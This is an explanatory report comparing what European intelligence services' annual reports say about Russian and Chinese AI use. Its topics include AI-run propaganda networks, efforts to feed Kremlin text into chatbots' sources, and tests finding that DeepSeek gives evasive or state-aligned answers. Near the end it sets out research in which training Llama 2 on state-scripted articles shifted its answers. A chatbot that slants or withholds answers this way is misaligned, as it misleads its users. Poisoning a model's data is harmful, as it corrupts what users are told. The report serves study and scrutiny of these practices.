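# What European intelligence services' annual reports say about Russian and Chinese AI

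## What are these reports, and what can a reader learn from them?

An annual threat report is an unclassified publication in which an intelligence or security service describes the dangers it sees to its country. The service also writes secret papers for ministers, generals and prosecutors, but the annual report is for members of parliament, journalists, company security officers, university administrators and the general public. Several services also publish an English edition, so they evidently expect readers abroad.

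Nearly all the current editions put Russia first among foreign states, and China usually comes second. AI mostly appears in chapters on other subjects, such as cyberattacks or propaganda. To judge such a passage, a reader needs to know which service wrote it, what that service's job is, when it stopped editing and how sure it was.

### Foreign, domestic and military services

A foreign intelligence service collects intelligence abroad. A domestic service counters espionage and subversion at home. A military service follows foreign armed forces and usually also protects its own country's forces from spies. Some services combine these jobs.

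Estonia clearly divides foreign and domestic intelligence between two services. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's (EFIS) *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026) has chapters on Russian foreign policy, Russia's special services and armed forces, and Asia. The Estonian Internal Security Service (KAPO) protects the constitutional order, and its annual review, the 28th in the series, covers Russian agents caught in Estonia, propaganda aimed at Estonians, extremism, state secrets and corruption.

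Three Norwegian agencies publish annual reports in the first quarter of the year, and the Norwegian Intelligence Service's (NIS) *Focus 2026* (2026) opens with a page on their roles. NIS is the foreign service. It answers to the Chief of Defence but also covers politics and economics. The Norwegian Police Security Service (PST), which publishes the *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026), answers to the justice minister and investigates crimes against national security, including espionage and terrorism. The National Security Authority advises organisations on protecting themselves and writes about vulnerabilities.

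The Dutch general service, the AIVD, does foreign and domestic intelligence work and intercepts communications, a combination it calls unique in the world. Its military counterpart, the MIVD, follows foreign armed forces, so the MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) covers the war in Ukraine and weapons more thoroughly. Dutch ministers decide which countries and themes the two services investigate and set them out in a joint order, whose contents are secret.

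Sweden's domestic service is the Swedish Security Service, or Säpo, which announced its current assessment in *The threat against Sweden is constantly changing* (2026). The military service, MUST, also protects the communications of Sweden's armed forces and civil defence from intrusion.

The German Interior Ministry's *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* is the longest report of the group. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), supplies the material for it. It has more than 450 pages, of which about 65 cover espionage, cyberattacks and other activity for foreign powers. Most of the rest concerns extremists inside Germany. The only heading about AI in the table of contents refers to its use by Islamists. By law, the BfV watches a list of hostile efforts, and a technology with no hostile actor behind it doesn't clearly belong on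 that list.

Other countries have similar series. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service, both a foreign and a military service, publishes a yearly outlook, most recently *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025). It is one of five recurring Danish assessments, according to the Center for Terroranalyse's *Vurdering af terrortruslen mod Kongeriget Danmark 2026* (2026); the domestic service, PET, writes the one on espionage. Finland's military intelligence published reviews in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026 (Chomsky, *Finnish Military Intelligence Review 2026*, 2026), so its series has only recently become yearly. Latvia's military service, MIDD (2026), reports on 2025 and looks ahead to the rest of 2026. Lithuania's civilian and military services write a joint assessment, the Czech domestic service publishes an annual report, and the Italian intelligence community reports each year to parliament.

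| Service | Newest edition | Publication and editing | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFIS (Estonia, foreign) | International Security and Estonia 2026 | Foreword of 10 February 2026 | 2025, with an outlook for 2026 |
| KAPO (Estonia, domestic) | Annual review 2025–2026 | 2026 | 2025 and early 2026 |
| NIS (Norway, foreign and military) | Focus 2026 | First quarter of 2026; editing closed 23 January | Current situation and outlook |
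| PST (Norway, domestic) | National Threat Assessment 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | Outlook for 2026 |
| Säpo (Sweden, domestic) | The Swedish Security Service 2025–2026 | 18 March 2026 | 2025–2026 |
| MUST (Sweden, military) | Annual Report 2025 | 2026 | 2025 |
| MIVD (Netherlands, military) | Openbaar jaarverslag 2025 | 21 April 2026 | 2025 |
| AIVD (Netherlands, foreign and domestic) | Jaarverslag 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 2025 |
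| BfV (Germany, domestic) | Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 2025, with a few later events |
| Danish Defence Intelligence Service (foreign and military) | Intelligence Outlook 2025 | 18 December 2025 (English edition); editing closed 2 December | Outlook of up to ten years |
| Finnish military intelligence | Military Intelligence Review 2026 | 2026 | Current security environment |
| MIDD (Latvia, military) | Report on 2025 | 2026 | 2025, with an outlook for 2026 |

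PST writes a forecast, while the BfV and the two Dutch services mainly review the previous year. Two reports with "2025" and "2026" on their covers may therefore cover much the same months. The delay between events and publication matters more for AI than for a subject like the Russian navy. The German report came out in the summer of 2026 but largely describes AI as it was in 2025.

### How sure are they?

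Intelligence services rarely know what a foreign government will do, so they use a fixed set of words to show how likely they think something is. In the scale PST prints, "highly likely" means there is very good reason to expect something, "likely" means there is good reason, and "even chance" means it is as likely as not. "Unlikely" and "highly unlikely" mean there is little and very little reason to expect it. The scale has no percentages, and PST defines these words only for politically motivated violence. It writes more loosely about foreign states, saying that it "expects" more Russian cyber operations in 2026 and that Russian intelligence "may see benefit" in sabotage, a phrase that commits PST to very little.

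Several services have written about a possible Russian attack on NATO, so it makes a good exercise in reading these reports. In February 2026 EFIS stated without qualification that Russia has no intention of attacking Estonia or any other NATO member in the coming year. It added that it is "likely" to reach a similar judgement next year. The first statement is about what the Kremlin wants now, while the second is a forecast with a stated likelihood. EFIS bases the forecast on steps Estonia and the rest of Europe have taken that force Moscow to calculate carefully. In the same report, EFIS calls a complete collapse of the Russian economy "highly unlikely" and expects that the Kremlin will "almost certainly" try again to take control of Moldova.

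Two months later the MIVD judged a conventional war with NATO practically out of the question for as long as Russia is fighting in Ukraine. It also judged that within a year after the fighting ends Russia could, in the most favourable conditions, gather enough strength to start a regional conflict with the alliance. This is mostly compatible with the EFIS sentence. PST defines a threat as an intention together with the capability to carry it out. EFIS was writing about intention, while the MIVD's one-year figure is a conditional estimate of capability. A newspaper could shorten the two judgments to "no threat" and "war within a year", and readers would think that the services disagree.

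In its three-page *Assessment of the threat from Russia* (24 September 2026), the Danish Defence Intelligence Service saw a "low but growing risk" of a limited Russian attack on one or several NATO countries that border Russia, possibly within months and even while the war in Ukraine goes on. It still considered a full invasion "highly unlikely" but did not rule it out. This is hard to reconcile with the Estonian judgement, whose twelve-month period had not ended. The two differ partly because they concern different events (a few long-range strikes, or a small force without insignia, is much less than an invasion) and partly because of the seven months of news between them. In a bad year, a service may replace the main finding of its annual report before the next edition is due.

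### Why secret services publish

Some services have to publish these reports. The Swedish government requires MUST to produce a yearly public overview of its work, and MUST chooses to add more, as far as secrecy allows, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Military Intelligence and Security Service MUST*. German law requires the BfV's report to include its staff and budget figures. In 2025 it had 4,649 employees, a hundred more than the year before, and received about €551 million from the federal budget, up from €504 million. The MIVD's report has a chapter called "accountability to society", on its legal powers and how well it keeps to the rules. The AIVD's report counts its output, including 93 official notices in 2025 that prosecutors and other authorities could act on. These reports don't replace confidential oversight. In Germany, the government must brief a parliamentary control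 panel on secret matters, and the panel also questions the heads of the services in public once a year.

The services stress public awareness most when they explain why they publish. PST wants companies and public bodies to use its assessment when they plan their own security, and it prints an address for reporting suspicions. A university that knows how a foreign state acquires technology may ask better questions about a research partner. KAPO likewise says that Estonia's security depends partly on people noticing suspicious activity and checking what they read. In Germany, publication is also a sanction. An organisation that the BfV names as extremist in the report normally loses its tax advantages, and the German Interior Ministry hopes exposure will make it harder for such groups to lobby and raise money.

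Foreign governments read the reports too. EFIS writes that steady preparation deters Russia, and a calm public assessment is a way of showing that preparation. Services can also use the reports to send a message to an ally. Denmark's December 2025 outlook was the first annual report by one of the country's intelligence agencies to name the United States as a potential security concern, according to High North News' *Denmark Sees US As Potential Security Concern*. It is unclear how much such signals achieve. In May 2025 the two Dutch services publicly exposed a Russian hacking group they call Laundry Bear, but a year later the MIVD reported that the group had not stopped.

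The remaining motive is to gain money and power, and the services and their ministers are open about it. Reuters' *Verfassungsschutz sieht Deutschland unter Druck* (2026) reports that Alexander Dobrindt, the German interior minister, called for "real secret services" with more powers online and the ability to take active countermeasures when he presented the BfV's report on 30 June 2026. The BfV is currently allowed to do little more than observe. Dobrindt makes the same case in the foreword to the BfV's report. The MIVD's director argues in his own foreword that technology and geopolitics make a new intelligence law necessary, and the AIVD writes that its legal framework needs to change.

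A threat assessment can come out very close to a spending decision. In Denmark, one day after the defence intelligence service's September paper on Russia, the government announced almost 800 million kroner a year extra for the police and PET, the domestic intelligence service, from 2027. The link is probably less simple than the headline of POV International's *Ny trusselsvurdering udløser 800 millioner ekstra til politi og PET* (2026) suggests when it describes the assessment as triggering the money. A government is unlikely to draw up a spending plan of that size overnight, and the money was not for the service that wrote the paper.

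So the services have a stake in how alarmed their readers are, but they don't always exaggerate. EFIS tells readers that there is no cause for panic and warns them against blaming the Kremlin for every coincidence. The MIVD received more reports of drones near airports and military sites in 2025, but concedes that it often cannot confirm that Russia was involved. Such statements are somewhat more credible because they don't help the services argue for larger budgets.

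### What the reader cannot see

The services withhold their sources. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service explains in its *Intelligence risk assessment* that it writes the public text from classified reports, which affects both the wording and the amount of detail. A reader cannot tell whether an unsourced statement about Russian use of AI is based on an intercepted order, a captured document or a trade magazine article. The BfV obtains a considerable part of its information from public sources.

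One page of KAPO's review contains both an account that outsiders can check almost entirely and a claim that they cannot test from the page alone. The account is of Svetlana Burceva, who wrote for a Russian state outlet under a pseudonym and whom an Estonian court sentenced to six years for treason and breaches of sanctions. KAPO draws on public court hearings and notes that the judgment is not final because Burceva has appealed to the Supreme Court. Just above this account, KAPO writes that Russian propagandists use AI to translate and spread their material automatically, but it names no campaign or program and gives no figures. The claim may well be true, and outside research can test claims of this kind.

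Domestic services have an advantage here because their cases sometimes end in court. Foreign and military services seldom have anything similar. Even domestic services' figures need careful reading, though. KAPO detected a record number of people working for Russian intelligence in 2025, and reads this as a sign of good prevention, not of a growing threat. That may be right, but a fall in the number could equally have been read as success. Without knowing how many agents went undetected, a reader cannot tell whether the record reflects good prevention or a growing threat.

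Omissions are the hardest part of these reports to interpret. The German Interior Ministry warns that its report is not a complete list of the groups that the BfV watches. The Dutch services' tasking order is secret, although the AIVD publishes its research priorities in a letter each December. A service that doesn't mention some use of AI may know nothing about it, may be protecting a source, or may consider the subject another agency's job. A reader can establish only what a service chose to tell the public and how prominently. That is still worth knowing, because companies, voters and most members of parliament have to act on the public version.

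### The AI terms

Artificial intelligence is a loose name for software that does tasks that used to require human judgement, such as spotting a tank in a drone's camera image or picking out the interesting documents from a stolen collection.

Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Chatbots such as the Chinese DeepSeek are a familiar example. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned the patterns of language from an enormous quantity of text and uses them to compose its answers piece by piece. Anyone who chooses that text, or slips material into it, can affect the answers.

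Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in early 2025 no longer is at the end of 2026. A hostile state does not need frontier models for everything. A cheap and rather old model can write a thousand passable social media comments in Estonian, so an intelligence service can have much to report about generative AI without discussing frontier models. Whether frontier models are a strategic threat is a separate question. Here, a strategic threat means a development that could by itself shift the balance of power between states or endanger a whole society, whoever causes it.

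## How do the reports say Russia and China use AI in influence operations?

An influence operation is a state's organised and often hidden effort to change opinions or decisions in another country. The people running one have to write and translate material, perhaps produce a video, and publish the material, often on a website made to look like a newspaper. They then need accounts to spread it. Two of the services also describe a newer task, putting text online so that chatbots will repeat it.

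The services mention AI in several of these jobs, and mostly in Russian hands. Few of them describe an operation in which somebody actually found it. They give some reason to think that AI lets propagandists produce more, and almost none to think that it helps them change minds. These are the main statements in the newest editions:

| Job | Service | State | What the service writes | Kind of statement |
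|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and translation | KAPO | Russia | AI translates and amplifies propaganda automatically | General, with no operation named |
| Text, images, video and sound | Norwegian Intelligence Service | Russia | AI makes large-scale production possible | General |
| Faked voices and faces | Norwegian Intelligence Service | Russia | Videos imitating news organisations and state leaders during European elections; cloned voices of experts and academics | Observed, without names or dates |
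| Faked voices and faces | German Interior Ministry | None named | Disinformation actors use deepfakes | General |
| False identities | PST | States in general | AI helps hackers make fake images, video, text and audio | General, with an expectation for 2026 |
| Feeding chatbots | KAPO | Russia | The aim is to fill the internet with Kremlin positions | General |
| Feeding chatbots | Norwegian Intelligence Service | Russia | Attempts to get manipulated information into Western models | Observed attempts |

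The services also write about fake newspapers and fake social media accounts, but the table leaves these out because the services don't say that AI runs them.

### Writing and translating

According to KAPO, EU sanctions have limited access to the large Russian state channels, so much of Russia's propaganda has moved to social media, where AI and the platforms' algorithms amplify it. Automatic translation probably matters more in Estonia than in Germany, because Estonian has only about a million native speakers and foreign propagandists used to need one of them to write it well.

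Svetlana Burceva, the writer whom an Estonian court convicted of treason, did the kind of work that AI could partly replace. The deputy editor of a Russian state outlet sent her assignments and told her what tone to take. Over a year she produced numerous articles that repeated a few messages, such as that Estonia is a failed state and that it persecutes Russians. A language model could write most of this in an afternoon. But KAPO believes that propaganda works better when local people present it as their own opinion, and AI can't so easily replace Burceva, an Estonian citizen, in that role.

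AI content on social media also doesn't reach some of the audience. KAPO says older Russian speakers in Estonia rely far more on Russian state television than on social media and continue to shape attitudes in their communities.

The Norwegian Intelligence Service (NIS) adds that the material isn't always recognisable as propaganda. Some of it exists only to start quarrels or distract from something else. This makes it easier to use a language model, because a comment meant only to annoy people doesn't have to be accurate or consistent with the previous one.

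The Swedish Security Service (2026), or Säpo, does not mention AI in its chapter on foreign influence. Elsewhere it says that new technology, particularly AI, strengthens those who wish to harm Sweden. PST also leaves AI out of its section on influence operations. It discusses faked images and voices under cyber operations, as a way to make a false identity believable to a particular victim.

### Fake videos and fake newspapers

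A deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording in which AI imitates a real person. NIS gives the most concrete examples, but readers can't look them up because it doesn't name the elections, news organisations or academics. Academics are a sensible choice for a forger because many have hours of recorded lectures online and few viewers know what they normally sound like.

The German Interior Ministry describes Storm-1516 more fully than any other Russian campaign, but its account does not mention AI. The ministry's section on disinformation refers to AI only in a general sentence about deepfakes. Storm-1516's operators publish false articles and videos, often on websites that imitate real news sites, and accounts with many followers then share them. The operators respond quickly to current debates in Germany. The campaign was active before the 2025 Bundestag election and continued afterwards.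 On 12 December 2025 the German government formally attributed it to Russia and summoned the Russian ambassador. The BfV did much of the preparatory work for the attribution.

The operators may well use AI anyway, but anyone with a printer, a shredder and a phone could have made some of the fakes from that election without it. *Verfassungsschutzbericht Brandenburg 2025*, from the state-level domestic service Verfassungsschutz Brandenburg, describes videos that appeared in Hamburg and Leipzig, in a passage that also covers Storm-1516. Some seemed to show people systematically shredding ballot papers. Others showed ballots from which candidates of the far-right AfD were supposedly missing. Election officials examined the papers in the videos and judged them to be fakes.

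The Brandenburg service also prominently features Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign known for copying the websites of real newspapers. Copying a page's layout and registering a similar web address are old tricks too. AI is more useful for filling the copied site with articles every day, and the articles are the hardest part for a visitor to trace to a machine.

### A network of 1,200 accounts

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency (2026), which identifies and counters foreign influence campaigns but isn't an intelligence service, described a case in much more detail on 31 August 2026. The case involves a network of about 1,200 X accounts that the agency calls Holiday. AI ran part of the network, which made more than 50,000 posts, comments and shares directed at Sweden and several other countries.

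Sweden's central bank noticed the first accounts after taking part in an exercise led by the agency. All the accounts in the Swedish part of the network were more than ten years old. In spring 2025 they changed names and lost all traces of earlier activity, and manipulated location data made them appear to be in Sweden. Old accounts look more trustworthy than new ones, and sellers can charge more for them.

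During 2025, some accounts consistently supported the government and others opposed it. Each had favourite subjects, such as immigration, the economy or the climate. When a politician made a proposal, one group praised it and another attacked it. Between political posts, the accounts wrote about Swedish football or looking forward to the holidays, probably to seem human.

The network went quiet in late 2025 and returned some months later. By then it had grown to its full size and was active day and night. The accounts now used sarcasm and humour, replied to real people, including some with large followings, and took up whatever subject was popular on Swedish X. They also joined in attacks on politicians, companies, public bodies and news organisations. The Swedish telecoms regulator and the agency reported the network to X, which closed all the accounts in the summer of 2026.

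The agency has evidence that a state ordered the network, and clear signs that a supplier in East Asia built it. That supplier advertises on Telegram and also sells hacking and smear campaigns. The agency has not made a definitive technical attribution and doesn't name the state. Some of the same accounts had previously targeted audiences in the United States, China and Taiwan, under other names and in other languages, probably for different customers. The supplier's location is therefore very weak evidence of who the customer was, and it could have been Russia, China or another state.

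EFIS's warning against blaming the Kremlin for every coincidence applies here. After public speculation about sabotage at Swedish mobile phone masts and water facilities, Säpo investigated and found that several of the incidents were accidents or vandalism by people with no foreign links. Säpo adds that a false accusation gives a hostile state what it wants without any effort on its part. AI will probably make such mistakes more common because it can write Swedish well enough to pass for a Swede, so people may mistake an angry Swede's writing for a machine's.

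### Feeding the chatbots

Propaganda can reach a chatbot through the text its language model learned from, much of which comes from the web. Many chatbots also search the web while they compose an answer, so an article published after the model's training can still affect the answer.

KAPO says Russia aims to saturate the internet with text that follows the Kremlin's positions, so that the growing number of people who use chatbots get answers that match those positions. Russia doesn't need to control a chatbot or break into anyone's systems to do this. NIS is more cautious about the results, writing that attempts to feed Western models have come to light but not saying that any worked.

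Neither service names an operation in these passages. Outside researchers usually discuss the subject in connection with the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in many languages. Such sites are of little use as newspapers if hardly anyone reads them, but programs that collect text can still copy their pages.

Researchers can test whether the method works by asking several chatbots about known false stories in different languages and counting how often they repeat the story, reject it or link to one of the suspect sites. The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. A few hundred planted articles will probably have little effect if thousands of reliable articles cover the same event, but they may be the only articles about an invented scandal involving a minor official. A high error rate on obscure inventions therefore wouldn't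 mean that chatbots are equally unreliable about the war in Ukraine. Even a wrong answer doesn't prove that the planting worked, since the chatbot could have picked up the same claim from an ordinary Russian news agency.

EFIS's complaint about the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek is separate because it concerns the developer's own product rather than an outsider's attempt to contaminate someone else's product.

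### Moldova, September 2025

EFIS describes Russia's whole attempt to bring down Moldova's pro-Western government in the parliamentary election of September 2025, not only the part that took place online. It writes that open-source information suggests Moscow spent around $150 million. That would be roughly $60 for each of Moldova's about 2.4 million inhabitants. Russia's Presidential Administration devised the campaign and ran it directly.

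EFIS says Russian-controlled television channels, newspapers, websites and social media spread propaganda and smears. Moldovan Orthodox clergy received training in Russia and then moved their own propaganda to social media, which EFIS considers one of the campaign's innovations. Russia set up, advised and financed opposition parties. Its helpers bribed voters and officials, used opinion polls to influence the electorate, and tried to manipulate the votes of Moldovans abroad. The campaign also included cyberattacks and bomb threats. EFIS adds that Russian services recruited around 150 men and had them trained at a holiday complex in Serbia for violent provocations during and after the election.

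EFIS's account does not mention AI, though it may have been used. Priests new to social media could have used a chatbot to write their posts, and so could the people running the websites. NIS mentions fake videos during European elections without naming the elections, and Moldova's would be an obvious candidate. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Information influence targeting European elections in 2025* identifies Russia as the main source of interference and the countries near it as the most exposed. Still, EFIS knew enough to describe the training camp and the payment methods, and it did not consider AI important enough to mention.

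The budget suggests why, since most of the activities required payment in one way or another, according to EFIS, and the money moved through covert payment schemes and cryptocurrencies. AI makes text cheaper, but text can't have been a large share of the spending, and AI doesn't make it cheaper to bribe voters or hire men willing to fight the police.

The campaign failed, and the governing party kept its majority. EFIS credits Moldova's government and law enforcement, which closed organisations working for Russia, detained people and blocked illegal money. It doesn't mention detecting fake videos or correcting false stories. Moldova's example is therefore a poor reason to prepare for an election mainly by buying software to spot deepfakes.

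Two other Russian influence efforts that EFIS describes at length also use traditional methods. In one, Russian research institutes try to renew contact with scholars around the Baltic Sea and pass what they learn to the Presidential Administration. In the other, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service helped set up an alternative to the Nobel Peace Prize, whose first winner, the African Union, received 30 million roubles.

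### More material, or more persuasion?

The Swedish network comes closest to a comparison of results before and after a technical improvement. In its second phase, its posts received more views and likes, and more real people replied to them. But several things had changed at once. The network was bigger, was active around the clock, wrote better and chose more popular subjects. The agency's account therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better AI and how much from the choice of subjects.

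Attention is also a poor measure of persuasion. Some of the people who replied were presumably telling the account that it was wrong. The network argued both sides of each question, so it can't have been trying to win Swedes over to one opinion. If it had an effect, it probably made the debate nastier or made Sweden look more divided than it is. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't.

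The campaign was not very large either. Its 1,200 accounts published 50,000 posts between the spring of 2025 and the summer of 2026, with a break of some months. That is about 42 posts per account, which one person could write in a week. The agency's point about cost is stronger, since a single computer can now run a campaign that used to need an office full of people.

Writing about disinformation in general, the German Interior Ministry says that operations try to reach as many people as possible but often fail, and that they mostly catch on at the political margins. Säpo likewise thinks that Russia has limited chances in Sweden, where support for Ukraine is strong and few people are receptive to pro-Russian ideas. The Brandenburg service is more worried. It argues that fake election videos often have an effect even if they are later corrected, because a vague feeling that something is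 wrong is enough to create doubt. The two German views are compatible if few people see the videos but some of them remain suspicious. Neither the ministry nor the Brandenburg service cites a measurement for its view in these passages.

AI developers have another kind of evidence, because they can see what users asked for. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia. Their users were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community and is based in Israel. Using a front organisation is another old method, which AI supported in this case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes more generally that hostile users typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other traditional tools.

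A ban doesn't necessarily end an operation. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's October 2025 misuse report, lists an influence campaign called Stop News as a repeat offender. A developer can also see only the activity on its own product. An operator who loses access to ChatGPT can move to another company's model or run a freely available one on a private computer, where nobody outside can read the requests.

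### China

The services write less about Chinese propaganda than about Russian propaganda, and much less about China's use of AI for it. The German Interior Ministry has a subsection on Russian disinformation but none on Chinese disinformation. It covers China under "influence" instead, and describes how China cultivates well-connected politicians, pressures universities through the Confucius Institutes, and uses business leaders whose companies depend on the Chinese market. Säpo writes mainly about China's economic aims, its theft of technology and its monitoring of dissidents. PST is an exception because it treats Russia and China together. It writes that both are developing new ways to make and spread content, with fake accounts, videos and paid influencers, but it gives no Chinese example there.

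OpenAI has much better evidence. In February 2026 it described a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the user asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports about a wider set of secret operations. OpenAI concluded from these reports that Chinese law enforcement was making a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. According to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026), the effort included using thousands of fake accounts, reporting dissidents' own accounts to the platforms, and using AI models to create and edit content.

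A second case followed in June, when OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably from China, whose users had tried to influence American arguments about AI. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who would encourage an influencer to go on criticising the United States. They asked ChatGPT for code that would log in to many accounts and manage their interactions on several platforms. They had it tidy up lists of usernames and links for spreadsheets, and they too asked it to polish their work reports. Much of this is office work, which saves a large bureaucracy time but doesn't make the propaganda more convincing.

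OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if readers connect opposition to AI with Beijing. One of the images it presents as likely Chinese propaganda is an altered picture of a data centre. OpenAI's interest doesn't make its evidence false, but many Americans dislike data centres for reasons that have nothing to do with China.

The European and American evidence probably differs for several reasons. The Chinese operations that OpenAI describes targeted Japan, the United States and critics of the Chinese government, so a European service that watches its own country's voters might never come across them. It would be most likely to notice operations against Chinese exiles in Europe. The German Interior Ministry lists AI among the ways authoritarian states intimidate their opponents abroad and names China as one of the states that pressure them, but it doesn't describe a Chinese case that involves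 AI. OpenAI's February case is such a case, but the company found it by reading a user's requests, which a European domestic service normally can't do.

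## Why does Estonia's foreign intelligence service call DeepSeek a threat?

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, from a company of the same name, became popular around the world in January 2025. In *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, a short chapter of its 2026 report, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (EFIS) warns that people who use DeepSeek help to train Chinese AI, and that the chatbot's answers spread a distorted, China-led view of the world among Western publics.

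EFIS tested DeepSeek's chatbot and printed some of its answers. Readers can ask it similar questions, so this chapter is easier to check than most of what the services write about AI.

### Do users train Chinese AI?

According to EFIS, every question someone asks DeepSeek helps train Chinese AI. China wants to use AI in smart cities, driverless vehicles, ports and power grids, and sees this as a new industrial revolution. This requires a lot of data about how people behave, so the state has encouraged Chinese citizens to improve the country's AI by using it. EFIS argues that DeepSeek's foreign users also help improve Chinese AI, whether they know it or not.

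EFIS gives no evidence for the words "every question". A company can learn from its users' chats, which show what people want and where the answers disappoint them. DeepSeek's own account, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, mentions only web pages and e-books as training data for V3-Base. This doesn't refute EFIS, because V3-Base is the model before DeepSeek tunes it to answer questions, and chats would be more useful for the tuning. But the connection to ports and power grids is weak, because a port needs data about ships and cranes, and Estonians' everyday questions won't help much with that.

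EFIS's claim can apply only to people who use DeepSeek's app, its website or its API, which lets other programs send questions to the company's computers. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model answers a question. As Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains, anyone can download such weights, run the model outside the developer's service and keep control of the data. Someone could run a copy on a server in Tallinn, for example, without sending any questions to DeepSeek.

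EFIS doesn't claim in this chapter that Chinese intelligence reads the chats. For an official or an engineer, that would be a more serious worry than the use of chats for training, because a single chat adds almost nothing to a model's training but can contain a confidential document.

### What EFIS asked

EFIS thinks many people in the West expect distortions only on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan, the Uyghurs and the Tiananmen Square massacre. It therefore asked DeepSeek mostly about Estonia and Ukraine.

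| Subject | DeepSeek's answer | Comparison that EFIS reports |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991, and the Bronze Night riots of 2007 | Relatively neutral | None |
| The 2023 statement by Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law | Often that it could not answer, in both Chinese and English; one Chinese answer that people had misunderstood the remarks, without saying which remarks | Western chatbots summarised the interview and the Baltic states' reactions |
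| Whether Estonia's foreign ministry has ever criticised China | A polite statement about good relations, with no mention of criticism | Western chatbots gave examples from recent years |
| Estonia's exit from the 16+1 format, China's forum with central and eastern European countries | No explanation in Chinese | The English answer explained Estonia's reasons |
| Russia's attack on Ukraine | About 80% Chinese official positions, with few details of the attack | None |
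| The killings in Bucha, near Kyiv | Civilian casualties and investigations, followed by China's position; no answer on whether Russia committed crimes there | None |
| Russia's attack in Donbas | China's calls for restraint, partly in the "we" form | None |
| Whether Chinese technology is safe | Yes, with assurances about strict rules and data protection | None |

The question about Lu Shaye matters most to Estonia, because a country without effective legal status would have a weaker claim to protection. But the answer about the foreign ministry may mislead more people, because a paragraph about friendly relations looks complete, while someone who reads "I am unable to answer" at least knows that something is missing.

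DeepSeek's answer about Bucha is better than EFIS's summary suggests. It mentions the withdrawal of Russian troops, the dead civilians and the investigations by the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, but not who killed the civilians. China's position takes up a little under a third of the words, compared with 80% in the general answer about the war. EFIS itself writes at the end of the chapter that DeepSeek occasionally promotes official propaganda.

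EFIS also sees a pattern over time, with DeepSeek giving neutral answers about older events and evasive ones about recent events. A simpler explanation is that the older questions had little to do with China, while the recent ones concerned Chinese diplomacy or a war on which China has an official position. Chinese models still avoid the Tiananmen Square massacre, even though it happened two years before Estonia regained its independence.

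### How good was the test?

EFIS doesn't say which DeepSeek model it used, when it ran the test, how it worded most of the questions or which Western chatbots it chose for comparison. It writes that DeepSeek "often" failed to answer about Lu Shaye, so it evidently asked more than once, but it doesn't say how many times. The number matters because chatbots generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Outsiders would need these details to repeat the test, and EFIS could have fit them in half a page.

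The choice of languages is a bigger weakness. EFIS reports answers in Chinese and English but none in Estonian or Russian, the languages that most people in Estonia would use. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* sets out a method for questioning chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to CEPA, an American think tank, DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, but several of its Russian ones endorsed Kremlin positions. The audit used only seven questions, but it suggests that EFIS may have missed the worst answers its own readers could get.

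EFIS also treats DeepSeek's descriptions of itself as evidence. The chatbot told EFIS that it follows strict guidelines, avoids sensitive information and does not spread misinformation, and EFIS concludes that under such rules almost any subject could be censored. But a chatbot usually can't inspect its own settings, so it writes a plausible description, and an American chatbot might well write a similar one. EFIS also takes the reassuring answer about Chinese technology as proof that DeepSeek isn't set up to discuss its weaknesses. To support that, EFIS should also have asked an American chatbot whether American technology is safe.

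Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) describes a test of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen listed instructions to focus on China's achievements and avoid negative statements, while for other countries it listed an instruction to be neutral and objective. This is only the model's description of itself, but the difference between countries makes the evidence more useful because it is harder to explain as generic chatbot politeness.

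### Where does "we" come from?

In its answer about Donbas, DeepSeek wrote that "we believe" one state's security should not come at the expense of another's. EFIS concludes that the chatbot lifts such answers from the statements of Chinese state institutions. The answer does resemble those statements, but the word "we" doesn't show that DeepSeek was copying from any text when it wrote the answer.

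Spokespeople for the Chinese foreign ministry say "we" when they explain China's position. If a model has learned from thousands of their statements, and a question prompts that kind of language, "we" is a likely next word. Tuning, in which the developer shows the model examples of good answers after the initial training, can have the same effect if those examples use official language.

There is good evidence that official text gets into the training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions,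 the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the term. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by excluding those sites.

The same researchers gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from this material. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, so those phrases were probably in their training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2, an American model, on additional Chinese articles without instructing it to support Beijing. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

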